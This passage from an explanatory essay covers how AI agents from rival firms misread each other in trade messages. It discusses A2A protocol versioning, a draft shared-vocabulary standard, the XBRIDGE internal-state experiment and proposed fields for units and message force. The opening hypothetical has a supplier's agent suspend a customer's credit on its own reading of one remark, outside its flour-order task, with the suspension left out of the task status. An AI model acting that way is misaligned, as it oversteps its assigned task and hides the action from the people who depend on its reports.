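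The remark about buying elsewhere is as ambiguous as it was by email. No standard field identifies it as a warning, so the supplier's agent relies on its own list of phrases, treats the remark as a threat, and suspends the chain's credit in the supplier's accounts. The task concerns a flour order, so its status need not show the suspension.

A2A handles mismatched protocol versions much better than mismatched units. If a client omits the version number, the server assumes version 0.3. A server that supports only version 1.0 then rejects the message with a specific error, so the developers know what to fix. Two agents that use different units get no such error, because each message is valid under the protocol.

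### Declaring a shared vocabulary

Some of these differences would become visible if agents declared the vocabulary they were using. *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a layer for this to protocols such as A2A. It calls such a vocabulary an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. The proposal was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a working draft from April 2026 that expires on 23 October, and has not been adopted as a standard.

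Each message would carry the name and version of its vocabulary, the skill it concerns and the goal of the exchange. The sender could also define a particular term. In the draft's example, a request for technical translation defines "LLM" as "large language model" rather than a master's degree in law. If the sender chose the legal meaning but marked the subject as computer science, the receiver's software should reject the message or ask for a correction.

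The agents would have to compare vocabularies before starting a task. They could go ahead if both used compatible versions of the same vocabulary, or if they had a table for converting between their vocabularies. Otherwise they would refuse the task or fall back on another method. This could help the flour firms even though neither suspects that "unit" is ambiguous. If the chain declares a bakery vocabulary and the supplier a milling one, their software will detect the difference before the task starts.

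It is less clear how well the conversion would work. In another example, software matches a request to summarise a radiology report with a skill for summarising clinical notes, with a confidence score of 0.91. The draft does not define this score as a probability. If it were the probability that a match is right, a message that depended on five such independent matches would have about a 62% chance (0.91⁵) of getting all five right. When several conversions are possible, each agent is supposed to apply its own local policy first, so two agents could resolve the same ambiguity differently.

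Zhang and colleagues do not supply complete vocabularies for particular industries, so millers and bakers would have to write their own, which fits Singh's view that each community needs its own standard. The draft also doesn't label a message's force, such as whether it is a warning or a threat. A sender can state that the goal is to order flour, but the remark about buying elsewhere would come under that goal in either case.

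### Exchanging internal states

Some researchers would prefer that models exchange internal states instead of words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues argued that a sentence conveys only part of a model's internal state, so sending the state itself might preserve more of the meaning. But models from different families represent information differently, so a receiver cannot use another model's state without some kind of conversion.

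*XBRIDGE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One model read a document, and another had to answer a question about it without seeing the document. When the researchers sent only converted internal states, the receiver often picked up the context but lost names, numbers and rare words. It scored only about 30% on a measure of how closely its words matched the correct answer. In a flour order, losing the number would be at least as bad as losing the unit.

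The researchers solved this by also sending the document's original words, converted into the receiver's vocabulary. The table gives average scores over seven sets of questions.

| Sender and receiver | No message | Text summary | Original words and internal states | Receiver reads the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 20.8% | 41.8% | 63.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen to Llama | 10.4% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
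| Mistral to Qwen | 20.8% | 44.1% | 65.0% | 55.2% |

The combined method beat text summaries on all seven sets for every pair, and was about eleven times as fast. But it passed on every word of the document, while the summaries left parts out. A receiver that read the whole document got between about half and nearly all of the same improvement. The researchers had also trained the connection between each pair on 587 examples from the same seven kinds of task, which probably helped. So the results are better evidence for sending the original words than for sending internal states.

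The method is also a poor fit for rival firms. Each would have to expose part of its model's internal workings, which A2A is designed to keep private, and somebody would have to train a connection for each pair of models. An investigator could read the words afterwards but not the accompanying states, and so would have more difficulty establishing what the sender had communicated.

### Can a protocol cover everything and bind everyone?

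Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols can solve the problem. They argue that nobody can specify one in advance for every situation, and that even a good one could not be enforced on agents controlled by different parties. They conclude that agents will need to be able to establish understanding as they interact.

A protocol that covers only common errors can still be useful, though they are right that no protocol can cover everything. In their maze experiment, a designer could have foreseen the confusion over coordinates, and one required field would have exposed it. For situations a designer cannot foresee, developers could agree on general principles instead of detailed rules, as in Hayler and colleagues' coordination-friendly definitions.

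No central authority can make every agent use a protocol, but a firm can refuse messages that do not follow it. For example, a supplier can require an A2A extension and reject any order without a unit. A large buyer or marketplace could impose the same rule on everyone it trades with. The receiving firm's software can check that the unit field contains "kg", but not that the sender weighed the flour correctly or is telling the truth.

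A threatener can exploit this by labelling its threat a warning. Such a label is cheap talk, but it can still be useful to the receiver if most senders are honest. In the earlier example of 80 warnings and 20 threats, a receiver that recognised every threat but mistook half the warnings for threats lost 560. If every honest sender labels its warnings and the receiver trusts the labels, it loses 240 when threateners also label their messages honestly. If all the threateners lie, the receiver gives in to every threat and loses 320, still much less than 560.

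That advantage shrinks as threats become more common. With 80 warnings and *n* falsely labelled threats, the trusting receiver loses 160 + 8*n*, while the suspicious one loses 480 + 4*n*. Their losses are equal when *n* is 80, so the trusting receiver does worse once threats outnumber warnings. A receiver known to believe every label would attract more threats and could reach that point quickly. It would do better to trust the label only where it can check the sender's reasons or past conduct.

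A trade standard could make false labels riskier by attaching commitments to them. An agent that labelled a message as a warning would commit its firm to the truth of the stated cause, such as empty stockrooms, and the firm would have to produce the records if asked. If someone outside the firm could check those records, this would catch an agent that disguised a threat as a warning by inventing a shortage, but not one that did so when the stockrooms really were empty.

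No published test appears to have had models from different developers do the same task once with free text and once with structured messages. The XBRIDGE experiment compared text with internal states instead. The case for structured messages therefore depends on experiments with individual features and on human practice.

### Features worth adding

The best-supported feature is a declared unit. A unit field takes almost no effort to add, and it clarifies a number much as an added line about the answer wanted clarified questions in Yang, Deen and colleagues' experiment. The unit should be one that both firms define the same way, such as kilograms, because "40 sacks" could still be ambiguous if one firm sells flour in 25-kilogram sacks and the other in 16-kilogram ones.

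The evidence for labelling force is less direct, since nobody seems to have measured how much the maritime markers help. In the negotiations where agents began to speak for the other side, they did so less often when they had to state their role before each message. Having to label a message's force might likewise make a sender consider whether it is asking, warning or threatening. Unlike the maritime markers, labels for agents would need to show whether the sender will carry out a plan anyway or only if the receiver refuses.

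A readback should state what the receiver plans to do, using the declared unit. The supplier's agent would then give its planned delivery as 40,000 kilograms. The chain's software could compare this with its own figure of 1,000 and stop the order without having to interpret language.

An agent also needs a way to ask questions with little overhead. A2A already has an "input required" task state, which lets the receiver pause and request information. In the block-building task, where each question led to a 5-point deduction, asking was worthwhile when confidence was below 75%. With a deduction of *c* points, the threshold would be 1 − *c*/20, so a 1-point deduction would raise it to 95%.

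Making questions easier to ask might not be enough for a model like GPT-5.1, which hardly ever asked any. A protocol could instead require the receiving agent to ask a question before certain actions, however confident it is. A good first case for this rule would be suspending a customer's credit because of one sentence.
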